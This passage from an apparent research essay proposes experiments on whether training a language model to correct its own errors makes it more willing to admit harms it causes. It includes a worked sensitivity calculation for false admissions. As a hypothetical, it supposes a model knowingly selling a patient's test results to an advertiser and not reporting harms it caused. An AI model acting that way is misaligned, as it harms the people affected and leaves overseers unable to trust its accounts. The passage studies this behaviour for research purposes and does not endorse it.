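Language models are of little use for testing whether error monitoring is a developmental stage. Developers choose the order in which a model is trained on arithmetic, confessions and moral philosophy, so the order in which its abilities appear may reflect the training data more than how the abilities depend on each other. Causal claims, however, are easier to test in models than in children, because researchers can train copies of the same model differently.

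A proper causal test would use two copies of the same model. One would learn to find and fix its own factual and mathematical errors, from training text that contained no apologies, moral language or admissions to a user. The other would practise the same problems for the same time without correcting anything. Both would then carry out long tasks in which they sometimes harm someone, and nobody would ask them about it afterwards. Li, Phuong and Tan's study doesn't meet these conditions, because they trained the model on admissions to a user and then asked it about its aims.

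The researchers would also have to count false admissions. Suppose that the copy without the training reports 15% of the harms it causes and also reports harm in 5% of the tasks where there was none. After training in self-correction, the other copy reports 30% of its harms, but its false reports rise to 20%. The trained copy reports harm more readily, but it is worse at telling whether it caused any. Its sensitivity, d′, is 0.32, compared with 0.61 for the untrained copy.

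The harms should include both accidents and deliberate acts. If a model sends a patient's test results to the wrong address, it has made a factual error, which training in error correction could help it notice. If it knowingly sells the results to an advertiser, there is no such error to notice. So if the model admitted deliberate harms more often after the training, that would be much better evidence that the training had affected something like conscience.

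Even a clear increase in admissions would have more than one explanation. In human writing, people who check their work carefully may also tend to admit what they have done. Training a model to check its sums could make it imitate that sort of person in other ways. The training would then help cause the admissions, but only because the model had already learned from human writing in which the two traits go together.

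Ryle's puzzle suggests a control for the likeness test. Researchers could look for a signal that follows both factual errors and moral wrongs, then compare its strength when the agent commits an act and when someone else commits the same act. A signal that only registers that something bad has happened should be about equally strong in both cases. If the signal is related to conscience, it should be stronger when the agent committed the act or mistakenly believes they did.
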